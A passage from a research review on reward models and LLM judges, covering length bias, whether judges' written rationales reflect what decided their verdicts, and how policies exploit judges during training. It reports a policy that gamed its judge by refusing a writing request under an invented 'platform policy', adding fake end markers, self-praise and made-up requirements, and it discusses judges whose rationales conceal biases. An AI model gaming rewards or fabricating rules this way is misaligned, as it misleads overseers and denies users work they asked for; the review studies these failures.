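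The correction did little general damage, lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the direction depends on the examples used to find it, and the best-of-N tests on AlpacaEval prompts used a new one built from AlpacaEval answers. The padded solutions also contain more explanation, so removing the direction may remove some of the credit that good explanations deserve.

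This method doesn't work on some other biases, which are harder to isolate than length. When Fein and colleagues tried to stop reward models from favoring answers that agree with a user's wrong suggestion, the models also became less likely to favor answers that agree with a correct one.

### Changing what the scalar model learns

The method in *DynaCF* acts earlier, by reducing the influence of training pairs that encourage the model to rely on surface features. Liu and colleagues apply their rule-based edits to the chosen answer and see how the current model's scores change:

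sensitivity = average change in the chosen answer's lead + μ × share of edits that reverse the ranking

weight of the pair = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

The constant μ sets the extra penalty for a reversal. If the chosen answer leads by 1.5 points before an edit and 1.1 after it, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair counts for 0.6 of its usual weight. No pair counts for less than a tenth of its usual weight, so every pair still contributes to training.

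On the hard comparisons, this raised Qwen3-4B's score by 8.7 points to 50.0% and Qwen3-8B's by 4.6 points to 54.4%. Scores on the easy comparisons barely changed. Training cost about 12% more. The smaller model now did about as well on hard comparisons as the larger model had with ordinary training (49.8%), but it still scored 41 points lower on them than on easy ones.

Updating the weights throughout training gave the best result. When Liu and colleagues computed them only once, before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.5% on the hard comparisons, worse than with no reweighting. A pair seems to become harmful only when the model starts using a surface feature to get it right, which a fixed filter on the data can't detect.

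Both of these methods need someone to specify the unwanted feature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this by dividing the model's internal representation into two parts. One part is meant to hold what causes people to prefer an answer, and the other irrelevant attributes such as length. The output layer receives only the causal part, and a penalty discourages the model from storing more there than necessary.

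A second output layer learns to predict the labels from the irrelevant part, while training changes the representation so that these predictions fail. Another component has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, which stops the model from discarding information.

If the labels are skewed towards long answers, this design could put length in the causal part, which determines the score. The second output layer would use any trace of length in the irrelevant part, so training would remove it from there, possibly moving it into the causal part. Length would stay out of the causal part only if it did little to help predict the labels once the model had recognised quality. Without extra information about which features matter, preference labels limit this method in the same way as ordinary training.

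## Do a judge's written reasons show what decided its verdict?

A generative judge may pick the longer answer because of its length and then write a rationale that cites accuracy or clarity. Length may therefore have decided the verdict even if the rationale never mentions it.

Ye and colleagues use a similar ability when they train Con-J with hints, since the base model writes reasons for whichever answer they tell it is better. Extra length could have the same effect, leading a judge to write reasons for the longer answer.

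Training on verdicts does little to prevent this, because the reward ignores the rationale. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, show this formally. If only a correct verdict earns a reward of 1, the average reward on a pair is

Σ P(rationale, correct verdict | input) = P(correct verdict | input)

The sum runs over every rationale the judge might write, so the content of the rationales drops out.

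Some rationales give both a sound reason and one related to length. In one of Con-J's examples, the question asks for the date 30 days before 12 August 2021. One answer gives 13 July with an explanation, and the other gives only a date, 12 July. Con-J picks the first, citing its "detailed reasoning process" and its correct subtraction. The dataset labels this verdict incorrect, but 13 July is the right date. It's unclear from the rationale whether the detail or the correct date mattered more. To find out, someone could move the explanation to the wrong answer and see whether the verdict changes.

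### What makes a rationale faithful

A judge's rationale is faithful if it states the reasons that determined the verdict. A rationale can be correct without being faithful, for example when the judge chooses an answer for its length and then points out a real error in the other one. It can also be faithful when the decision is bad, as in "I chose answer 2 because it is longer."

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, start from this formal condition:

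P(verdict | evidence, rationale) = P(verdict | evidence)

The evidence is everything in the texts that should affect the decision. Someone who knows the evidence should not be able to predict the verdict any better by also reading the rationale. However, a judge that writes "I compared both answers carefully" every time meets this condition without explaining anything. A judge that reasons before choosing can fail it merely because its rationales are sampled randomly, and two of them may lead to different verdicts on the same evidence.

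Nobody can list all the evidence a judge uses, so Tapwal and colleagues instead test cue invariance by changing an irrelevant cue, keeping the texts fixed, and checking whether the verdict or the rationale changes. A judge can fail this test and still be faithful if the cue changes its verdict and its rationale cites the cue as the reason.

To test whether a judge's rationale is faithful, researchers change a cue to see whether the verdict changes, then check whether the rationale mentions the cue. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses the term "unverbalized biases" for factors that influence decisions but never appear in the stated reasoning. Its method uses language models to suggest which factors to test, so researchers don't have to think of each one themselves.

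### Verdicts that follow invented labels

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, applied the two-step test to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. After each pair they added invented labels, such as "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)." They then swapped the labels and calculated two figures:

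verdict shift = share of pairs where the judge picks answer 1 − the same share with the labels swapped

acknowledgment rate = share of rationales that mention the label

On ELI5, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950. With the labels swapped, it picked the first answer 42% of the time, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Labeling one story human-written and the other machine-written shifted Gemini's verdicts by 22 points.

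None of the rationales mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

The verdict shift is a net figure, so with 100 pairs, a shift of 30 points means at least 30 verdicts changed, and more if some changed in the opposite direction. A shift of 4 points may come from only four verdicts, which is too few to establish a bias.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the results for the date and education labels on the stories. Positive shifts favour the story labelled as new or as written by an "educated" author.

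| Judge | Date: verdict shift (points) | Date: acknowledged | Education: verdict shift (points) | Education: acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

A faithful judge needs to mention a label in its rationale only when the label decides the verdict. Education labels changed at least 74 of Qwen3's 100 verdicts, but only 13% of its rationales mentioned them.

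Acknowledgment also depends on the task. On ELI5, education appeared in 76% of Qwen3's rationales and 58% of Gemma's, and the date appeared in 57% and 46%. Despite being mentioned, the date still shifted verdicts by 32 points for Qwen3 and 37 for Gemma.

A rationale that mentions a label doesn't prove that the label influenced the verdict, either. On ELI5, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of rationales and Gemma in 25%, but their net shifts were only −3 and 0 points. Searching rationales for suspicious words can therefore miss real biases and flag judges that don't have them.

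Neither study used length as a cue, and the second matched the ELI5 answers to within 20% of each other in length. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may acknowledge such labels more or less often.

### Length as the hidden cue

Length is harder to test than a label because changing it means changing the answer. It is also harder to tell whether a rationale mentions length, since "more comprehensive" could refer to extra words or to useful content, while a reference to "2025" is unmistakable. If researchers know the added text is redundant, they can at least tell that the praise is false.

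Tapwal and colleagues did test length. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries, with redundant text added to one summary in each pair. The team prompted the judges in three ways:

- In the direct version, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation.
- In the criterion-guided version, it assesses accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- In the evidence-first version, it writes notes on each criterion with supporting quotations. It can't change these notes afterwards, and it must base its scores and verdict on them alone.

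The ranges in the table cover the five judges.

| Prompt | Shift of verdicts towards the padded summary | Rationales aligned with the length cue |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4–11 points | 30–55% |
| Criterion-guided | 9–14 points | 48–70% |
| Evidence-first | 0–2 points | 15–26% |

Criterion-guided judging did worst on both measures. One possible reason is that "completeness" gives the judge a way to justify rewarding extra words. Asking for more structured reasons can evidently strengthen length bias and make the rationale more misleading.

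When an answer was made longer, the rationales also changed on pairs where the verdict stayed the same. On a scale where 0 means identical text, the average change was 0.22–0.28 with criterion-guided prompts and 0.08–0.11 with evidence-first ones.

An aligned rationale does not necessarily acknowledge length, because it may praise the padding as "detail" instead. The scoring was automatic, and Tapwal and colleagues say the results may depend on the scorer. They report no confidence intervals.

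The evidence-first judges also had the advantage of declaring most pairs a tie, which makes a judge hard to sway. When they saw no labels or added text, they called 82–94% of the pairs a tie, while the direct judges called none. Ties were usually the right verdict here, since two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But the experiment doesn't show whether the evidence-first judges would recognise when a short summary is better.

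In the study's label tests with the direct prompt, Mistral and Zephyr preferred the same summary in all 1,000 pairs, whether the labels were correct or swapped. If the judges had been following the labels, swapping them should have reversed the preference.

### Reasons written before or after the verdict

In both studies by Marioriyad and colleagues, the prompt lists the chosen answer before the reason. A language model writes text in order, so if the judges followed this format, their reasons came too late to affect the verdict. Con-J writes its rationale first, so the near-zero acknowledgment rates may not apply to judges like Con-J.

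A judge's written reasons can agree with its verdict without having caused it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict with judges that wrote one afterwards. In seven of eight settings, the critiques written afterwards agreed with the verdict more often, even though they couldn't have influenced it.

When a judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning often determines the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes such a judge's verdict as a transcription of a choice it has already made in prose. Length can still influence that prose, for example if the judge looks harder for faults in the shorter answer. The faults it lists would then cause the verdict, but the rationale would omit why the judge looked harder for them in that answer.

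### The quality of Con-J's rationales

Ye and colleagues scored Con-J's rationales in mathematics for correctness (1 to 5), meaning whether the analysis is accurate, and consistency (1 to 3), meaning whether the rationale favours the same answer as the verdict. Neither score measures faithfulness, because a rationale can be accurate and agree with the verdict without having caused it.

GPT-4o rated the rationales Con-J wrote at six stages of its training, from 2,000 to 64,000 pairs of contrasting judgments. As Con-J's verdicts became more accurate, its rationales became more correct but slightly less consistent with the verdicts. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because the labels supervise only the choice of answer, so training improves the choice more than the reasoning.

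Six graduate students then rated judgments by Con-J and the untrained model on 100 questions, with three ratings for each.

| Average human rating | Untrained model | Con-J |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (out of 5) | 2.95 | 3.47 |
| Consistency (out of 3) | 2.91 | 2.87 |

The students largely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.79 for correctness and 0.85 for consistency. GPT-4o agreed less with the students' majority rating, with alphas of 0.44 for correctness and 0.65 for consistency. The alpha for correctness was 0.62 on questions where GPT-4o had picked the right answer and 0.13 on those where it hadn't. Ye and colleagues therefore left the questions GPT-4o got wrong out of their analysis of training.

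Whenever GPT-4o and the students disagreed about consistency, GPT-4o gave the higher rating. In some of the rationales it overrated, it wasn't clear which answer the praise referred to. Its ratings probably overstate Con-J's consistency.

Con-J's verdicts were right 59.9% of the time when GPT-4o rated consistency at 1 or 2, compared with 85.0% overall. Many of the rationales with these low ratings criticise both answers or don't take a side, which suggests the questions were hard for Con-J. Ye and colleagues propose treating low consistency as a sign that a person should check the verdict. This check wouldn't catch a length-biased judge that confidently praises the longer answer and then picks it.

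In one example, Con-J reaches a correct verdict that its rationale doesn't explain. Soldiers are building a 2,000-metre line and average 350 metres a day for the first three days. The question asks what daily average they need over the last two. The first answer is 700 metres, and the second is 475, which is correct. Con-J picks the second, but its rationale describes the first as accurate and the second as correct, which gives no reason to prefer either.

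Choosing better training examples didn't make the rationales more consistent. Ye and colleagues trained one judge only on top-graded rationales and another on lower-graded ones. The first scored 4.25 for correctness and the second 4.15. For consistency, they scored 2.85 and 2.87, both below the untrained model's 2.90.

All these ratings concern judges trained on ordinary data. Ye and colleagues report none for the judges trained with verbosity bias, so it is unknown how often those judges cited length, or praised "detail", when they chose a longer wrong answer.

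### Supervising the reasons

Training on verdicts alone can leave a judge with poor reasons for correct choices. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' reasons with those of human experts. In one case, a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. The experts prefer the second of two answers, partly because the first leaves out the game's name and exceeds 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both choose the second answer too, but o3 gives three of the experts' four reasons and o3-mini gives none. The reasons o3-mini gives include the answer's emoji and a heading that claims to respect the limit, though it doesn't check the length.

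Of the 19 models tested, the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. This figure measures agreement with people, not whether a model's stated reasons decided its verdict. The emoji and the heading may have decided o3-mini's verdict. If so, its rationale was faithful, even though its judging was superficial.

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that depended on both the verdict and the reasons. Agreement with human reasons had declined when judges were trained on verdicts alone, and the new reward raised it from 25% to 37%. *R-Align* (2026) uses a similar rule, which gives no reward for a correct verdict if the analysis is flawed.

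Sun and colleagues score rationales without relying on human reasons. They check whether a rationale's claims are valid, whether those claims support the verdict, and whether the rationale covers the important differences between the answers. When all the sampled judgments of a pair reach the right verdict, the researchers train the judge to prefer the one with the best rationale over the one with the worst. With their full method, Qwen3-8B scored 76.2% on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% when trained on verdicts alone.

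Better rationales can thus accompany better verdicts, but a high score doesn't show that a rationale gives the real reasons for the verdict. A judge could pick an answer for its length and then write a valid, thorough case for it.

### Useful without being faithful

Writing a rationale can improve a judge's verdict even when the rationale misstates what decided it. For example, a judge writing about an answer's "clarity" may work through a calculation and find a mistake. The mistake may then change the verdict, even though the rationale still gives clarity as the reason. Con-J's greater robustness with rationales is therefore consistent with the fact that they sometimes fail to explain its choices.

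A judge could also openly state that it prefers longer answers and apply that preference every time. Its rationales would be faithful even though its verdicts would be useless for detecting padding, so robustness and faithfulness need separate tests.

### Tests that connect the rationale to the verdict

Editing a rationale can show whether the verdict depends on it. Researchers keep the question and answers fixed, change one claim in the rationale, and let the judge write a new verdict. If they delete "answer 1 contains a calculation error" and the verdict stays the same, that claim wasn't necessary, though another claim may have been enough to produce the verdict. They should remove any sentence that states the winner, because the judge could copy it.

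A more informative version swaps whole rationales between an original pair of answers and a copy in which one answer is padded. The invented figures below show how often a judge picks the answer that is padded in the copy.

| Answers shown | With the rationale for the original pair | With the rationale for the padded pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 50% | 62% |
| Padded pair | 53% | 65% |

Padding raises the rate from 50% to 65% when each pair keeps its own rationale. Changing only the rationale adds 12 points and changing only the answers adds 3, so most of the bias passes through the rationale. Someone reading the rationales might notice the bias, for example as praise for thoroughness. If the figures were reversed, most of the bias would bypass the written reasons. A rationale for the padded pair may refer to text that the original pair doesn't contain, which complicates the comparison.

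Passing a rationale to another judge tests whether it contains useful information. Ye and colleagues gave Con-J's rationales to the untrained model, which then chose more accurately, especially when the rationales came from later in Con-J's training. GPT-4o's rationales helped about as much as those from the fully trained Con-J.

This doesn't show that the rationales explain Con-J's own verdicts. A rationale that calls one answer correct reveals Con-J's choice, and the weaker judge can improve just by copying it. A stricter test would remove such statements and keep only the specific observations. To test for length bias, researchers could give a second judge the rationales from a judge trained on biased data, but not the answers. If the second judge tended to pick the longer answer, it would be getting that bias from the rationales.

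Researchers can also look for causes inside the model. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found a direction corresponding to length in the internal state of each of 41 open judges. Removing it while the judges were running changed the measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Agreement with human labels stayed the same, so removing the bias didn't by itself make the judges more accurate.

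They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict human preferences from the judges' internal states. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, while the probes matched them 84.6%. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. A judge's internal states can therefore contain information about which answer is better that its verdict doesn't reflect.

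Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that a probe can read, information that changes the verdict when altered, and information that the judge actually used. Their experiments establish the first two but leave open what information the judge used, which a faithful rationale would have to include.

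## Does a judge that passes these tests stay reliable when a model is optimised against it?

A judge that passes these tests may still be unreliable when a policy is trained against it, because the tests use a fixed set of answers. As the policy learns to raise the judge's score, it writes different answers, which the judge may misjudge. In one experiment, a policy earned nearly perfect scores by refusing harmless requests and then praising its own refusals.

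### How training changes the answers

RLHF usually rewards a policy for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Lamparth and colleagues use the standard formula for a policy that balances the two perfectly:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(reward / β)

Suppose one in 10,000 of a policy's answers contains a trick that wrongly earns 5 extra points from the judge. A test set of 300 of these answers has only a 3% chance of including the trick. If β, the constant that sets the strength of the penalty, is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the trick by e^(5/0.5), or about 22,000, so the trick appears in 69% of answers.

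Best-of-N sampling is much less likely to expose the trick. If the judge picks the best of 64 answers from the original policy, only 0.6% of prompts will have any answer that contains the trick. A judge can therefore work well in best-of-N sampling and still fail in training.

Test sets such as JudgeBiasBench include altered answers that a policy would rarely write, but they cover only biases that researchers thought of in advance.

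### What can happen when developers correct a bias

Lamparth and colleagues analyse what happens when developers correct a reward for one bias and then train a policy with it. For length, the basic correction is

corrected reward = reward − g × length

Here g is the slope of reward against length among the test answers, with the other measured features held constant. On those answers, the corrected reward has no linear dependence on length, and its dependence on the other features is unchanged. The correction therefore always looks successful on the answers used to calculate it.

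To find out what it does in training, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained with the corrected reward to one trained with the original reward. Both start from the same model and use the same β. Two quantities describe the difference:

Δⱼ = average of feature j with the corrected reward − average with the original reward

ΔJ = average true quality with the corrected reward − average with the original reward

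The features that matter here are irrelevant ones other than length, such as sounding confident or flattering the user.

| Outcome | Other irrelevant features | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Success | No change (every Δⱼ = 0) | Rises (ΔJ > 0) |
| Success with side effects | At least one changes | Rises |
| Bias substitution | At least one changes | Falls or stays the same |
| Overcorrection | No change | Falls |
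| No effect | No change | Stays the same |

"Overcorrection" here means any correction that lowers quality without changing another irrelevant feature, not only one that creates a bias against long answers. The correction may subtract too much, which a smaller correction would fix. Longer answers may also really have been better, in which case the correction removed credit they deserved, and changing the size of the correction generally won't fix that.

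Under the definitions, a change in either direction counts as a side effect, so a length correction that also made a policy flatter its users less would still be a success "with side effects".

### Why a fixed test set can't tell these outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed test set can distinguish success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. Let T describe everything a benchmark could measure on the test answers, namely the joint distribution of

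(original reward, corrected reward, true quality, all features)

A benchmark B is any calculation based on T. The theorem says that for any β > 0, there are four starting policies for which

B(T₁) = B(T₂) = B(T₃) = B(T₄) for every benchmark B

but training with the corrected reward leads to a different one of the four outcomes for each policy. The result covers ranking accuracy, the correlation between reward and length, and the main scores of RewardBench and RM-Bench. It holds even if the benchmark has access to true quality, which real benchmarks don't.

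A simple example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose that

true quality = quality

reward = length + confidence + quality

corrected reward = confidence + quality

Each feature is normally distributed across the starting policy's answers, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In these answers, length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and σ with quality, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

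Training on a reward raises the features in it, along with any features that tend to occur with them. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the average length by −1/β, the average confidence by −ρ/β and the average quality by −σ/β. With β = 1 and illustrative correlations, the results are:

| ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
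| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward, correction and test set, and only the starting policy differs. In the substitution row, the starting policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident and worse, so a correction that shortens its answers also makes them more confident and worse.

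The theorem shows that a correction can fail unnoticed, but not how often this happens. The theorem also depends on using the same test set for different starting policies. If developers built a new test set from each policy's own answers, T would differ between the four cases. In this example, developers who knew the true quality of those answers could then measure ρ and σ and predict the outcome. Most public benchmarks use answers from other models, so they don't provide this information.

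Even with the starting policy fixed, a benchmark that measures only rankings can miss a change in the scale of the scores that matters for training. Halving every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on training as doubling β. In the earlier example, the trick would then be worth 2.5 points instead of 5 and would appear in 1.5% of answers after training instead of 69%. Correcting a bias often changes the scale, so two judges with identical accuracy can produce very different policies.

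The choice of test answers can also change the correction. In another of the paper's examples, the reward includes the square of the targeted feature, so its slope depends on the feature's value. If that feature is length, test answers of average length give a g of 1.0, and the correction lowers quality by 0.10. Test answers 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average give a g of −1.4, so the correction adds a bonus for length, which happens to raise quality by 0.14 in this example.

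There is some evidence that benchmark scores fail to predict training results. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model on RewardBench was the weakest.

### What would be enough to tell them apart

Conversely, a second theorem shows that a benchmark can identify the outcome correctly if it can also use answers from the two trained policies. This follows directly because ΔJ and every Δⱼ are differences between averages over those answers, and the outcomes are defined by whether these differences are positive, negative or zero.

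The theorem has three technical assumptions:

- Rewards and features are bounded on the starting policy's answers. Normal distributions are not, so the proof of the first theorem cuts them off at a large finite value.
- No feature is an exact linear combination of the others on the test answers.
- Each feature can vary while the others stay the same.

The last assumption can fail for length. For example, a very short answer has little room for exclamation marks, so their number can't vary freely at a fixed length. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their categories as approximations in such cases.

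The bigger practical obstacle is that the benchmark requires knowing the true quality of each answer and every irrelevant feature. For open-ended answers, researchers have to replace true quality with an imperfect measure such as factual accuracy. A policy could also exploit a feature that nobody listed, so a real test can show at most that none of the measured biases got worse.

The theorem also covers only averages, which can hide changes that cancel out. Averages from real samples are almost never exactly equal, so researchers need a margin of error to decide what counts as no change.

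### Penalising length in training

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with a scalar reward model from the Skywork-V2 family. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

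They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs of 600 steps for each. At λ = 8, an answer 100 tokens longer than another must score 8 points higher to get the same reward.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of stated confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
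| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the probability that the model states higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence carries no information. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change.

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so RLHF alone didn't cause these changes. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

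Lamparth and colleagues classify this result as harmful substitution, in which confidence replaces length as the feature that training exploits. They point out that reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores and that a length penalty discourages hedging. But phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" add tokens, so the length penalty alone might lead a policy to drop them, even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. Training a policy with the length penalty and no reward model would help to separate these explanations.

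The classification also treats TriviaQA accuracy as a measure of true quality. The training prompts came from UltraFeedback, a varied set of instructions, and the answers to those may have improved in ways that TriviaQA doesn't measure. Even so, a drop of 15 percentage points in factual accuracy is a large loss in exchange for answers that are 17% shorter.

A length penalty could also strengthen a bias towards flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict online. Other users had judged these people to be in the wrong. Answers that took their side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. When the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict, there was no reliable link with length. In the training experiment, the length penalty had no significant effect on how often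 the model gave in to users, so it remains possible, but not demonstrated, that penalising length increases flattery.

### What 30 papers on reducing bias measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers that propose or test ways to reduce bias in preference learning. None reported enough to establish success by the survey's definition.

Five of the methods lowered true quality in at least one setting, according to the papers themselves for three and the team's own re-evaluation for two. Twelve other papers tested a trained or selected policy and found that quality improved, but they didn't track a stated list of other biases, so they could have missed side effects. The remaining 13 didn't measure the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. No paper measured the policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the Llama experiment.

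Given the gaps the survey found, we can infer little from a reported reduction in length bias about what a policy will learn instead. The methods may still work well, even if the papers report too little to prove it.

### Training policies against generative judges

The theorems apply to any judge whose output can serve as a numerical reward, including generative judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such judges stay in training.

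They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model, as a stand-in for true quality. It gave answers to a wide range of instructions a score from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples. Liu and colleagues then trained smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict these scores:

- The non-reasoning judges learned to write the score immediately.
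- The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores, and then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded scores close to those of gpt-oss-120b.

Both kinds are generative judges, not scalar reward models.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small chat models for up to 1,200 steps. To calculate the reward, Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. For example, if a judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the reward is 7.4. After training, gpt-oss-120b scored the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

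Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b were very different. The table compares these scores with how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Training judge | Agreement on the fixed test set | Policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
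| Non-reasoning, 14B | 0.878 | Low |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with grading criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 0.897 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 0.851 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, full training | 0.859 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, full training | 0.893 | High |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on the fixed test set didn't predict how well policies trained with that judge would score. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b less often than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, but gpt-oss-120b gave much higher scores to the policies trained with it. Adding detailed grading criteria made the non-reasoning judge the most accurate in the table, but its policies still failed.

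When the policy was trained against a non-reasoning judge, its scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall. In tests with the 14-billion-parameter judge, penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent the fall.

Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens of reasoning. Policies trained with the 43-token version failed most severely, and only those trained with the 982-token version consistently scored highly. On this evidence alone, judges that reason at length appear much safer to train against.

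### High scores for refusing to answer

The high scores didn't reflect real quality. When Liu and colleagues read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to deceive its judges. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to become successful. The policy did the following:

1. It refused, claiming that "platform policy" didn't allow it to write text.
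2. It wrote a marker that appeared to end the answer.
3. It added a comment that the refusal was correct and well explained.
4. It made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the made-up policy as real, wrote "There's no adversarial content" and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The team inspected more than 100 of the trained model's answers, and all of them used the same strategy. The judge's instructions already included a rule against answers designed to win a high score, and rewriting the instructions to target this trick didn't help.

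The scores of policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the policies had learned a strategy like this one. A shorter experiment could have missed it.

The tricks also worked on a different judge. Liu and colleagues tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. They also tested a second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares two answers instead of scoring one. Style control is a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting.

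| Model | Creative writing, with style control | Creative writing, without | Hard prompts, with style control | Hard prompts, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained with a scoring judge | 89.6% | 85.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |
| Llama 8B, trained with a comparing judge | 90.8% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| o3 | 92.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% | 80.8% |

With style control, the policy trained with a comparing judge nearly matched o3, a far stronger model. The policy's answers included false end-of-text markers, repeated self-praise and invented requirements that the answers then met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and marked down the other answer for missing them.

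Style control lowered this policy's scores by 8 to 11 points, which suggests that its answers were longer or more heavily formatted than the baseline's. The policy still ranked near the top. Correcting a benchmark for length evidently doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting it in other ways.

The two kinds of judge may have failed in different ways. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges exploited flaws that gpt-oss-120b didn't share, so its scores revealed the problem. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and probably inherited some of its weaknesses, so policies that fooled them fooled gpt-oss-120b too. Judges trained only with reinforcement learning fit this explanation, because they weren't trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and policies trained with them didn't get high scores from it.

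The same could happen with length. If the judge used in training and the judge used for evaluation both favour long answers, a policy can keep raising its scores from both by padding its answers.

### Answer length when generative judges supply the reward

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) give some direct evidence on length. They trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward depended on the total weight of those criteria. The team tried 12 judges and had three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) evaluate the trained Qwen3 models.

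Agreement with the stronger models again did not reliably predict training results. The table shows some scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy on the hard medical questions. F1 measures agreement on which criteria an answer meets, with a maximum of 1.

| Training judge | Agreement (F1) | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
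| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| No training | – | 0.16 |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same agreement, but training with Gemma as the judge doubled the policy's score, while training with Qwen halved it. Plesner and colleagues didn't repeat the runs under controlled conditions, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Answers to the legal and financial questions became much longer with every judge. By the end of training, they averaged about 4,900 tokens, up from about 1,900 for legal questions and 2,400 for financial ones. The limit was 5,000 tokens, so the answers might have grown longer without it. By the end, 35% to 96% of answers were cut off at the limit, depending on the run.

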